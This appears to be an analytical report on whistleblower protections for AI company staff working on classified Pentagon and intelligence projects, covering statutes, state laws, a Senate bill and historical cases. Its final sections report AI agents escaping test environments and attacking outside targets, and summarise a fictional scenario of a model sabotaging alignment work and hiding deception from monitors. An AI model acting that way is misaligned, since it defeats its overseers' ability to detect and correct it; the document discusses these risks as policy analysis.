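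The bigger gap is that section 4701 does not apply to intelligence agencies, according to *Scope of subpart* in DFARS, part of the Pentagon's procurement rules. It also does not protect employees of their contractors if the disclosure relates to an intelligence activity or if they discovered the problem while working for an intelligence agency. Two engineers at the same company who find the same fault in the same model could therefore have different rights if one supports an Army supply office and the other supports the NSA.

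The same rules bar the Pentagon from awarding contracts to companies whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to its investigators. The rules do not mention agreements that stop employees from reporting a danger.

### Employees of intelligence contractors

A separate law covers many of the people whom section 4701 leaves out. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, or 50 U.S.C. 3234, an intelligence contractor's employee may report to:

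- supervisors in her own chain of command, and supervisors at the company or the agency who are responsible for the subject, up to the heads of both
- the appropriate inspector general or the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community
- the director of national intelligence
- the congressional intelligence committees or any of their members

The subjects are similar to those in section 4701 and include substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. Ordinary mismanagement is enough here, whereas a Pentagon contractor's employee has to show gross mismanagement.

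In 2022, Congress added the contractor's own supervisors to the list of recipients. The 2018 text in ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections* did not include them, so an engineer who told her manager about a concern had no protection under this section.

Enforcement is much weaker than under section 4701, because Congress left it to the president and did not give employees an express right to sue. There is also an exception for a company that punishes an employee under a government directive, if the directive leaves the company no choice and the official who issued it had the authority to do so. An agency official's request to dismiss an engineer would not qualify.

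The two laws also define intelligence agencies differently. The exclusion in section 4701 covers the whole intelligence community, including the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Section 3234 covers six named organizations, such as the CIA and the NSA, and any others that the president has determined work mainly on foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Neither law might protect someone who supports an Army intelligence unit that the president has not designated. The hypothetical researcher whose model drops reports may be in this position, since the military analysts who use the model could well belong to such a unit.

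People who work for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including contractors, can also take an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern appears credible, and the agency head then has seven days to pass it on. A serious deficiency in an intelligence operation qualifies, and an AI model that drops reports seems to be one. Because a difference of opinion about public policy does not qualify, officials might reject an engineer's view that the model is too unreliable for choosing targets, so she should limit her report to the model's failures.

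### Retaliation through a clearance

President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, *Protecting Whistleblowers with Access to Classified Information* (2012), banned retaliation through security clearances. Congress later passed a similar ban and extended it to contractors' employees in 2018. The congressional ban applies across the government, so it should help even the researcher who falls between the two contractor laws.

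Under the directive, an inspector general reviews the complaint and may recommend that the agency reconsider the clearance. If that fails, the employee can request a review by three inspectors general from other agencies, but the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community decides whether to convene them. The panel has 180 days to complete its review and can also only make a recommendation. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation and report back within 90 days on what they did. The directive creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

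The directive also does not let anyone take secrets to the press or the public (Aftergood, 2012, *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers*).

### Reserve officers

A separate law, 10 U.S.C. 1034, protects members of the armed forces. Nobody may restrict their lawful communication with a member of Congress or an inspector general, or punish them for it. They can also tell their chain of command about lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger. The protection covers reports they make off duty, which should help part-time officers.

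A member of Detachment 201 has two careers, though, and the law protects the less valuable one. If the Army stopped giving Andrew Bosworth assignments because he had warned Congress about a model, he could complain to an inspector general. But the remedies are military, such as correcting his service record, and would do little for him if Meta pushed him out because its customers were angry.

### State laws

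Most leading AI developers are in California, whose general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that this law doesn't cover reports of dangerous conduct that is legal. For example, if a company releases a model after tests show it can give someone real help with a biological weapon, an employee who tells the government is protected under the statute only if the release breaks a law. Similarly, a federal law on trade secrets gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret to officials in confidence, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law.

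Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies complained in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

California partly closed the gap with SB 53, in force since January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate.

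Each of those terms is narrow. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who installs models for the military may not be covered. A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It must also arise in one of three ways: help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. A model that quietly leaves reports out of its summaries fits none of these categories, even if more than 50 people die as a result.

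SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Together, these provisions exclude most military uses from the law. California could hardly have avoided this, because states have little power over what the Pentagon keeps secret.

The law does help staff indirectly, because it bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports such a statement is reporting a violation of law, so California's general whistleblower statute protects her even if she is not a covered employee.

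New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, deal mainly with what companies must publish and report. The two states' general whistleblower laws probably matter more for staff. Both protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when no law has been broken, and neither requires anything close to 50 casualties. On this point, Illinois protects AI engineers more broadly than California does.

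### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on May 15, 2025, with two other Republicans and three Democrats. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the bill would protect AI employees who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, whether or not the company has broken a law. The protection would cover reports made inside the company or to the government, but not to the media.

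The bill would cover dangers to national security as well as to public health or safety, which would remove the doubt about whether a fault that mainly threatens soldiers counts. But it would probably not free a cleared employee from her duty of secrecy, so she would still have to report to someone allowed to hear the details.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its phrase about failing to respond appropriately, because a company could point to any response, however feeble, and argue that the employee had no protection. They also want the bill to cover people whose visas depend on their employer and outside evaluators who test a company's models.

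Congress does not seem close to passing the AI whistleblower bill. In June 2026, Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed the bill's latest action as its referral to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), updated in August, listed only one enacted measure among the AI bills it follows, a law on intimate images. Unfinished bills expire when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will very likely have to reintroduce theirs.

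### One finding in five people's hands

Suppose a model that analysts use on a classified network hides its own errors, and five people know or suspect it. Four of them work for companies with Pentagon or intelligence contracts, and the fifth works alongside such companies.

| Person | How the person knows | Whom the person may tell | Protection from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleared researcher | She saw the commercial version hide errors in the company's own tests | Managers, the safety team, Congress, an inspector general | Section 4701, if her company is a Pentagon contractor and the danger is specific enough |
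| Cleared employee on a Pentagon contract | She saw it happen on the secret network | Cleared managers with a need to know, contract officials, the inspector general, Congress by a secure route | Section 4701, with a right to sue, and the ban on clearance retaliation |
| Cleared employee on an intelligence contract | He saw it happen on the secret network | Cleared supervisors with a need to know, an intelligence inspector general, the director of national intelligence, the intelligence committees | Section 3234, without a clear right to sue, and the ban on clearance retaliation |
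| Detachment 201 officer | He learned of it on duty | Military superiors with a need to know, an inspector general, Congress by a secure route | Section 1034 for his military career, and little for his civilian one |
| Non-citizen colleague | He guesses it from what cleared colleagues ask him to test | The same people as the uncleared researcher | The same as hers on paper, but he may lose his visa with his job |

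The uncleared researcher can speak the most freely, but her evidence is the weakest. She can describe her tests to the whole safety team, while the three people who saw classified material can't tell the whole team what they saw. But she can't show that analysts are affected, and her company can answer that the military's version is different. None of these laws would protect her if she went to a journalist.

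The cleared employee on the Pentagon contract is in the best legal position because she has direct evidence, can report to several recipients and has a right to sue. She still has to be careful when reporting to Congress. Members can receive classified information without a clearance, but their staff need one, and section 4701 creates no new right to disclose it. The safest course is to ask the inspector general or a committee's security staff how to deliver the details.

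The intelligence contractor's employee can report a concern to nearly as many people, but if his company dismisses him, he depends on officials for a remedy. Some of them may work for the agency whose project he criticized.

The officer is allowed to tell a general and a senator but not his own company's head of safety. If his company competes with the model's developer, the people he tells may also wonder about his motives.

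The non-citizen has signed no government secrecy agreement and seen nothing secret, but his guess may still be right. He can take it to his manager or an inspector general as a guess, but he should not press a cleared colleague to confirm it, because she would break the law by confirming it and might have to report him for asking. If he holds an H-1B visa and loses his job, he generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, so a court order reinstating him two years later might come too late to help.

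### How well the official routes work

Inspectors general uphold only a small share of the reprisal complaints they receive from service members and contractors, and close most without a full investigation. Many complaints concern ordinary quarrels with a boss or fall outside the law, so the low rate isn't necessarily a bad sign. But it does make the cases that inspectors general publicize a poor guide to a researcher's chances of having a complaint upheld.

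The case closest to Detachment 201 also involved a part-time officer. On December 10, 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general announced that a civilian employee at the Army War College in Pennsylvania, who resented a Reserve colonel's communications with members of Congress, had improperly influenced an Army colonel to remove the reservist from his duties at a seminar for senior leaders (DoD OIG, *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, 2025). The inspector general recommended that the Army secretary consider remedying the removal and taking action against the employee.

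The announcement does not name the complainant, but the details seem to match a complaint made on behalf of Col. Earl Matthews, a Reserve lawyer assigned to the War College. Whistleblower Aid (2024), a group that represents whistleblowers, has published the complaint, which appears to date from October 20, 2023. If it is the same case, the colonel waited almost 26 months for a finding, by which time an AI developer would probably have replaced its model several times. Even then, the Army secretary had only a recommendation to consider.

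The most relevant case is probably the Red Hill fuel leak, which contaminated drinking water in Hawaii in 2021. An Air Force colonel retaliated against an Army major who had spoken about the leak to Congress and a Pentagon watchdog, according to *Colonel Retaliated Against Major for Talking to Congress About Red Hill Contamination* (2025), a Military.com article about the investigators' report. The major faced retaliation even though the danger was obvious, with fuel in people's tap water. An AI model that omits reports would be much harder to explain to an investigator.

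Officers have also used clearances to retaliate. An officer at a Navy cyberwarfare group in Maryland reported that a commander had inaccurately claimed "mission-ready status," and the commander then recommended revoking the officer's clearance. The inspector general found this was retaliation, according to The Daily Muck's *Reports of Reprisal by Navy Official Substantiated*. An engineer who reports that a model is less ready than its sponsors claim would be making much the same accusation.

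These findings show that inspectors general sometimes rule against senior people and that the ban on clearance retaliation has some force. Inspectors general also investigate companies. DoD OIG's *Administrative Investigations* lists an April 2025 report on a reprisal complaint against Honeywell, a large defense contractor.

When the work is secret, outsiders learn less about how complaints turn out, so an AI researcher who wants to know has little information. In February 2025, the inspector general closed an investigation into the withdrawal of one whistleblower's classified access. The public got the records eleven months later, with much of the text blacked out, according to The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report*.

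### The September 2025 changes

On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers that the inspector general's office had been "weaponized" and ordered changes to how the military handles complaints. Robert Garcia and Adam Smith, the senior Democrats on the House Oversight and Armed Services committees, described the changes and objected to them in a letter (House Oversight Democrats, 2025).

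Officials now have seven working days to assess whether a complaint is credible. The lawmakers feared that a complaint might fail only because nobody had finished assessing it in time. Investigators must also reject complaints about events more than a year old unless there is "new compelling evidence," a term the memorandum does not define. Repeat and "frivolous" complaints go into a tracking system, and the memorandum mentions prosecution for false statements. A separate memorandum indicates that Hegseth wants to end anonymous complaints, at least in discrimination cases.

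Hegseth has a reasonable point about delay. An officer under investigation can miss a promotion while the case is open, even if the accusation is false, and a two-year wait is bad for the accuser too, so faster screening could help both.

A cleared AI researcher would worry most about another change, which requires investigators to send the person under investigation a written update every 14 days, including the investigators' next steps. The lawmakers warned that this could lead to retaliation, pressure on witnesses and destruction of evidence. The updates are also more likely to reveal who complained when few people could have done so. If only four people on a secret project know how the model behaves, the official who runs the project could probably work out who complained from the first update.

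Hegseth addressed the memorandum to the secretaries of the military departments, and the lawmakers asked how far it applied to each service's inspector general. The memorandum cannot override the statutes, so a contractor's employee should still have three years to complain under section 4701. But someone deciding whether to report may well have heard about the speech without knowing about the statute.

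### What companies tell their staff

No AI company appears to have published a procedure for raising concerns about classified work. OpenAI has said that it does not prohibit staff from disclosing information to law enforcement. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) objects that this does not clearly promise that staff won't be punished for such disclosures, and does not seem to cover disclosures to Congress.

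They also quote AI employees from an anonymous survey. One did not know of any government channel and believed that using one would breach the company's confidentiality agreement. Another thought that an anonymous tip to journalists might work best for an urgent concern. Three or four quotations are weak evidence about a whole industry, but a cleared employee who shared the first view might not make a report that the law protects, and one who acted on the second could go to prison.

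SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This system works well for ordinary products but poorly for secret projects, because an employee who typed classified details into the company's web form would commit a security violation, and most directors could not lawfully read those details.

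A company could fix part of this by adding a few sentences to its policy. An employee with a classified concern could use the ordinary form to say only that she has one, without naming the project, and a designated person with the right clearances would then arrange to meet her. That person should work on safety rather than security, because a security officer's first duty is to find out whether anyone has mishandled secrets. The employee would give up her anonymity, but she probably had little to begin with on a small classified project.

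### Possible repairs

LawAI argues that a federal AI whistleblower law should create a formal place to report, such as a hotline or a designated office, so that employees know where to go and their reports reach someone able to understand them. LawAI suggested using the part of the Commerce Department that had been collecting safety information from AI developers, if that program survived.

For classified work, the idea would require a named official with clearances, technical staff and the right to enter any project where someone reports a dangerous fault. Giving the official access to every compartment in advance would defeat the purpose of compartments, but an agency could be required to grant access within, say, a week of a report.

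An inspector general's office seems the best place for this person. The Pentagon buys the models, so a Pentagon official outside that office might hesitate to delay a system that commanders want. The Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models, so employees might not want to give it evidence against their company. All the federal laws described here already allow reports to inspectors general, so the Pentagon's inspector general could appoint an AI specialist without waiting for Congress. The office's independence has limits, though, since President Trump has dismissed 19 inspectors general, according to a Senate Democratic report that Garcia and Smith cite.

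Reports sent to a single official could also go unanswered. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the official to tell the relevant committees, in secret if necessary, how many reports are open and how old they are. Reporting to an official also creates a security risk, because anyone who hears a secret might leak it. But an engineer who doesn't know whom to trust might try several people, so having one well-known recipient would probably reduce the number who hear the secret.

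Closing the gap between sections 4701 and 3234 would be simpler. Congress could use the same definition of an intelligence agency in both and let intelligence contractors' employees sue when the government fails to act. Federal courts already handle classified evidence in criminal cases, and a judge could hear the sensitive parts in private to address the usual objection that a trial might expose secrets.

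An engineer who suffers retaliation could win her case and still lose much of the pay she expected. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The federal bill would award double back pay, but courts disagree about whether pay includes shares that the employee has not yet earned.

Delay may be the hardest problem to fix. Under the bill, an employee would normally complain to the Labor Department first. Wilson and colleagues describe the case of John Barnett, a Boeing employee who raised safety concerns and complained to the department. Its investigation took nearly four years, and three more passed before he gave his deposition. Wilson and colleagues want whistleblowers to be able to go to federal court if the department has not decided within 180 days. That would help an engineer who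 has lost her job, but analysts may need to know about a faulty model within days. This is a reason to give the cleared recipient the technical staff to test the model and the authority to warn its users.

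## Whether commissions and clearances weaken safety dissent

The case that commissions and clearances weaken safety dissent rests on five premises:

1. Some facts that matter for AI safety now arise in classified work.
2. Few people may know them, and citizenship, vetting and willingness determine who those people are.
3. Those people pay more for speaking than other employees do.
4. Company leaders with military ties are less ready to hear objections to military uses of AI.
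5. Official reporting routes don't make up for the loss.

If all this is true, people outside the companies will learn less about dangerous AI systems, and learn it later. The premise about company leaders has the least evidence behind it, but the conclusion could still be true even if that premise were false.

In 2026, AI company employees dissented openly by signing letters, backing a lawsuit, resigning and publishing essays. Their statements, which they could make because the matter was not classified, give some idea of what a cleared colleague would have had to leave out.

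### Safety facts that arise in secret

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that Google had affirmed it could not veto uses of the models and had committed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. If Google loosens a filter for a classified project and the model then behaves badly, the evidence will be on the classified network and perhaps nowhere else.

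More than 580 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that the company cannot monitor its AI on classified networks cut off from the internet, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who joined OpenAI in 2026, worries that national security agencies are taking over the evaluation of advanced models from civilian standards bodies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). If they do, the agencies judging a model's safety could also want to buy it, since the Pentagon has asked for $58.5 billion for AI and related command systems in fiscal 2027.

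However, nearly all the serious problems that insiders described in 2026 came from unclassified work. The military also mostly uses versions of commercial models, so a general flaw will usually appear first among the millions of ordinary users. The issues that arise only in classified work are narrower, such as how a model handles intelligence reports, what officials ask it to do and how often anyone checks its answers.

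The premise is well supported, but for now it covers a fairly small share of what there is to know about AI safety. That share would grow quickly if Ball is right about testing.

### Who gets to know them

Many of the people who objected most strongly in 2026 could never have gotten a full clearance. After Google's deal, DeepMind staff in the United Kingdom began trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI developer (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Most of those staff are presumably not US citizens. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security at Google and a professor in Austria, resigned over the classified work. In a letter to colleagues, he wrote that Google's management had "lost its moral compass," according to TechRadar.

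Employees like these are unlikely to volunteer for classified projects, but that may have little effect on who does the work, since the great majority of Google's staff did not sign anything or resign in protest.

Someone who joined a project to help soldiers may also be angrier than anyone when the tool fails those soldiers. Roy Woodruff, the best Cold War example of a cleared dissenter, was himself a nuclear weapons designer.

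The group is certainly selected by citizenship, because the government's rules require it. It is probably small, though no AI company has published a number. It is plausible that its members are more compliant, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### What people could say in 2026

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March over its Pentagon agreement. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." She added that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined," according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. She could say this without using secret information because the two sides had discussed the terms in public. A cleared employee could legally have made the same complaint from public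 information, but she would have had to consider whether readers might take her words as a hint about something classified, and her security office would have wondered the same thing.

The brief that AI employees filed in support of Anthropic on March 9 also relied on opinion and public facts. More than 30 people from OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed it in a personal capacity. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). Nearly 900 employees of the two companies had signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*).

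Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how employees organized. In February he read in the press that Google was close to a deal, and he posted an objection in a discussion channel for DeepMind staff. More than 125 people reacted with a heart. Turner privately contacted people who had reacted, and he and a few friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed basic red lines. He also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Experts in military and surveillance law praised the proposal.

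Someone who objects to a fault on a secret project could do almost none of that. She could not post her objection in a company-wide channel, see who agreed, or show a draft to outside lawyers. This seems a bigger loss than the silencing of any one person, because a lone employee is easy to dismiss as difficult, and need-to-know rules make it hard for her to find out whether she is alone.

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing toward AI that improves itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the safety work was real but inadequate for the pressure it was under. Because his criticism was a judgment about an industry, a person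 with a clearance could have published much of it after careful review.

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon may be more telling. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon while still working there. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." If the state of that alignment research had been classified, officials would have had to approve his statement about the missing plan, and they might well have refused.

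Secrecy would have weakened David Robinson's case the most. He said he had led the writing of the safety reports that came with OpenAI's major launches, and he resigned in the fall after three and a half years. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing what goes wrong "guarantees periodic failures," according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). His evidence was a series of incidents since the start of the summer in which AI agents escaped controlled environments and attacked outside targets, including a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* describes.

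If those tests had been classified, Robinson could have written that AI companies should copy the layered safeguards of nuclear power plants, but he could not have explained what led him to that view. OpenAI would also have had much less to answer. In fact, it replied publicly that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

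Speaking out can harm employees' careers even when the government has classified nothing. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Bot Mutiny cites, though nobody has reported a connection to Robinson. In 2024, a consultants' report on AI for the State Department found that many worried staff expected to lose influence over future decisions if they went public, according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. A clearance adds the risk of prison for disclosing classified information, a duty of secrecy that continues after the job ends and, for compartmented work, review of later writing.

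The strongest counterargument is that a leading AI researcher who loses a clearance can still find plenty of commercial work. She also takes no extra legal risk when she complains to a cleared manager who has a need to know. The case that commissions and clearances weaken dissent is therefore strong for public statements and for organizing colleagues, but weak for objections inside the project.

None of the people who spoke out appears to have said whether they held a clearance, so there is no known case from 2026 of a cleared AI employee publicly describing a danger found in classified work. This fits the argument that clearances weaken safety dissent, but it would also be true if cleared staff were few, had found nothing serious, or had their complaints resolved quietly.

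### Whether leaders with military ties listen less

Google's leaders ignored their staff without holding Army commissions. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis belongs to Detachment 201. In February, Turner emailed both of them and the head of Google's cloud business about the company's work for immigration agencies. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, none of them replied. Senior managers later insisted that Google would not sign the Pentagon deal. Hassabis passed the 25-page proposal to senior policy staff, who, as far as Turner could see, did nothing with it before Google signed.

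Turner also asked Dean to use his influence against the deal. Dean had pledged in 2018 never to support the development or use of autonomous weapons and had signed the brief for Anthropic, but Turner doubts that Dean pressed Google to refuse. Dean had left Google by early August, and no public information links his departure to the deal. Turner acknowledges that he is an unhappy former employee describing private conversations that nobody else can check. But even on a more generous account, money and fear of the government seem enough to explain why Google signed.

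Google's change since 2018 supports the same conclusion. That year, employees objected to Project Maven, in which Google's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon. Nolan notes that their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work. By 2026, Google had removed the language on weapons from its published AI principles, and it signed the deal despite its employees' objections. Its chief executive had not been made an officer in those eight years, so a commission for him does not explain the change.

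For part of this period, OpenAI's executives included an Army reserve officer, Kevin Weil. Nobody has reported what role, if any, he played in the Pentagon agreement. Kalinowski described her objection as a governance concern and expressed "deep respect" for chief executive Sam Altman and the team.

The evidence that commissions and clearances weaken safety dissent is indirect. It includes the research on military doctors and the questions about divided loyalty at Microsoft's Israeli office. Another argument is that officers answer to superiors. A former Pentagon official asked The Intercept whether a one-star general who saw a serious problem with OpenAI's systems could report it "without the Defense Secretary moving them around." But he was talking about a career officer. As a reservist, Andrew Bosworth has much less to lose from a bad posting and might be more willing than a general to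 report a problem.

Present evidence only weakly supports this premise. A better-supported version would be that staff keep quiet because they expect, fairly or not, that an officer won't listen. Meta could test this by anonymously asking its engineers whom they would tell if they objected to a military project, and comparing the answers from Bosworth's part of the company with the rest.

### The Szilard petition

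In two older cases, cleared people at nuclear weapons laboratories objected through official routes. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, drafted a petition to President Truman. Szilard and 69 colleagues signed the final version, dated July 17, asking Truman not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

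Szilard could circulate the petition in Chicago because his colleagues there already knew the secret. Scientists at the project's site in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed a similar one. Szilard also sent his petition to the physicist Edward Teller at Los Alamos, who showed it to Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, and decided not to circulate it. The scientists could not tell Congress, the press or the public that there was anything to object to.

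Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, sent the petition to the Army side of the Manhattan Project in late July. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until August 1 and then sent it to the secretary of war's office. Truman almost certainly never saw it, and the first bomb fell on Hiroshima on August 6. When Szilard tried to publish the petition later that month, the Army classified it as secret, although the bomb was already public knowledge. The petition stayed out of public view for more than a decade.

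The petition would probably not have changed Truman's mind. James Byrnes, who became his secretary of state that July, had already heard Szilard's arguments in May and was unimpressed. The signers also didn't know what the United States had learned about Japan's willingness to surrender. Project leaders did take some interest in their scientists' views, and Compton had 150 of them in Chicago polled in July. The largest group, 46 percent, wanted a military demonstration in Japan and a new chance to surrender before full use of the weapon.

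Still, Groves controlled the petition's route to the president, and the petition might have delayed his project. He could block it simply by taking his time, without refusing to deliver it.

### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff's objection was closer than Szilard's to an AI researcher's warning about a faulty model, because it was technical rather than moral and political. In the early 1980s Woodruff ran nuclear weapons design at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. One of his projects was the X-ray laser, a device that would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. It had become one of the great hopes of President Reagan's missile defense program.

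In December 1983 Teller, the laboratory's most famous scientist, wrote to Reagan's science adviser that the laser was entering its engineering phase. Woodruff thought this was badly wrong, because his staff were still trying to establish the basic physics. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, would not let him send it. A year later Teller told senior officials, including the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, that a future desk-sized version might shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. Woodruff drafted another correction, and Batzel again stopped him from sending it.

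Woodruff's boss, whose laboratory was getting a great deal of money and attention from the program, stopped him from correcting Teller. Secrecy law did not prevent the correction, since everyone involved had a clearance. But secrecy explains why blocking Woodruff worked so well. He could not take his figures to a newspaper or a scientific journal, and physicists outside the program could not check Teller's claims.

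Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985. The laboratory moved him to a lesser job and a small office that colleagues called "Gorky West," after the city to which the Soviet government had exiled the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov. He filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore, and the dispute became public in 1987, nearly four years after Teller's first letter. Woodruff then got a better position, leading work on verifying arms treaties. The X-ray laser program had not produced a working weapon when the government ended it in the early 1990s.

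Teller's defenders argued that he was describing what the laser might become and that optimism is normal in weapons research. Woodruff supported the research and objected only to Teller's claims. But a negotiator who believed Teller might have turned down a good arms treaty to protect a weapon that did not exist.

Review by a rival laboratory did work. Cleared scientists at Los Alamos examined the test results and found that Livermore's instruments had probably made the laser look brighter than it was. They had the access and skill to check, and their jobs did not depend on Livermore's success. This is an argument for giving cleared researchers from a second company or a government laboratory the right to test an AI model on the network where the military uses it.

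### Whether official routes make up the loss

A researcher today has better options than Szilard or Woodruff had. She can go to an inspector general or a member of Congress without asking her director, and the law forbids her employer to punish her for it. If Woodruff could have counted on this protection in 1983, he might have reached the White House within weeks.

These routes are slow, nobody has to follow the recommendations they produce, and too few of the officials involved understand AI. Even when the routes work, they do little for outsiders. If an inspector general reads a researcher's report and the Pentagon fixes the model, soldiers are safer, but a hospital that uses the commercial version may never hear about the fault.

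The Pentagon may already have withdrawn several bad models after cleared staff complained, without the public knowing. The claim that official routes for raising concerns don't inform the public is therefore well supported, but it is much less certain that they fail to get dangerous systems fixed.

### A deceptive model that few people can examine

Some writers think secrecy would do far more harm if the danger came from the AI system itself. They worry about a model that is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers intended, and capable enough to hide the difference.

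In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo expects that a company that built AGI would keep it secret for months while using it to develop even stronger systems. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Only "a few dozen people" would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would be reluctant to consult outside experts, because each one might leak.

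Kokotajlo also explains why a company might bring in the president early. A president who first hears about the project from a whistleblower may shut it down. But his first thought about the whistleblower will be "Traitor!" if the company has already told him that the technology must be kept from China.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, depicts this at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, only 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 people in government officially know what its best model can do. Of those employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 work on alignment.

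In May, a Pentagon contract gives everyone who works on the models two months to get a security clearance. Most employees get one, but some non-Americans, people with "suspect political views" and "AI safety sympathizers" are "sidelined or fired outright," the last group "for fear that they might whistleblow."

That sentence is a prediction in a work of fiction, and real events support only parts of it. Non-citizens do lose access to classified projects. The two-month deadline looks very optimistic, since a contractor's first Top Secret clearance now takes about eight months on average. No AI company employee is known to have lost or failed to get a clearance because of views on AI safety. Still, the prediction isn't absurd. Officials removed Oppenheimer partly over his technical advice, and the orders against Chris Krebs and the law firms show that a president can use clearances against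 critics.

The scenario is mainly about how hard it would be to catch a deceptive model. OpenBrain uses an older model to help oversee its newest one. In September, the older model finds that the newest does better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to it, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work. Probes of the new model's internal activity also detect the concept of deception when there is no reason for it to appear. None of this is proof, but ten alignment researchers have to use it to persuade executives who believe that a Chinese rival is two months behind.

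Among thousands of researchers, some would probably try a test that the ten had not thought of. The larger group would also have different employers and less to lose from a delay. If vetting had already removed the most worried people, those who remained might be more inclined to accept an innocent explanation.

In the story, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model, and disaster follows. In the other, it slows down and brings in outside researchers. The clearances do not stop the leak, but publicity only creates a chance to stop the model. That seems a roughly accurate picture of what dissent can do.

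### The case for secrecy

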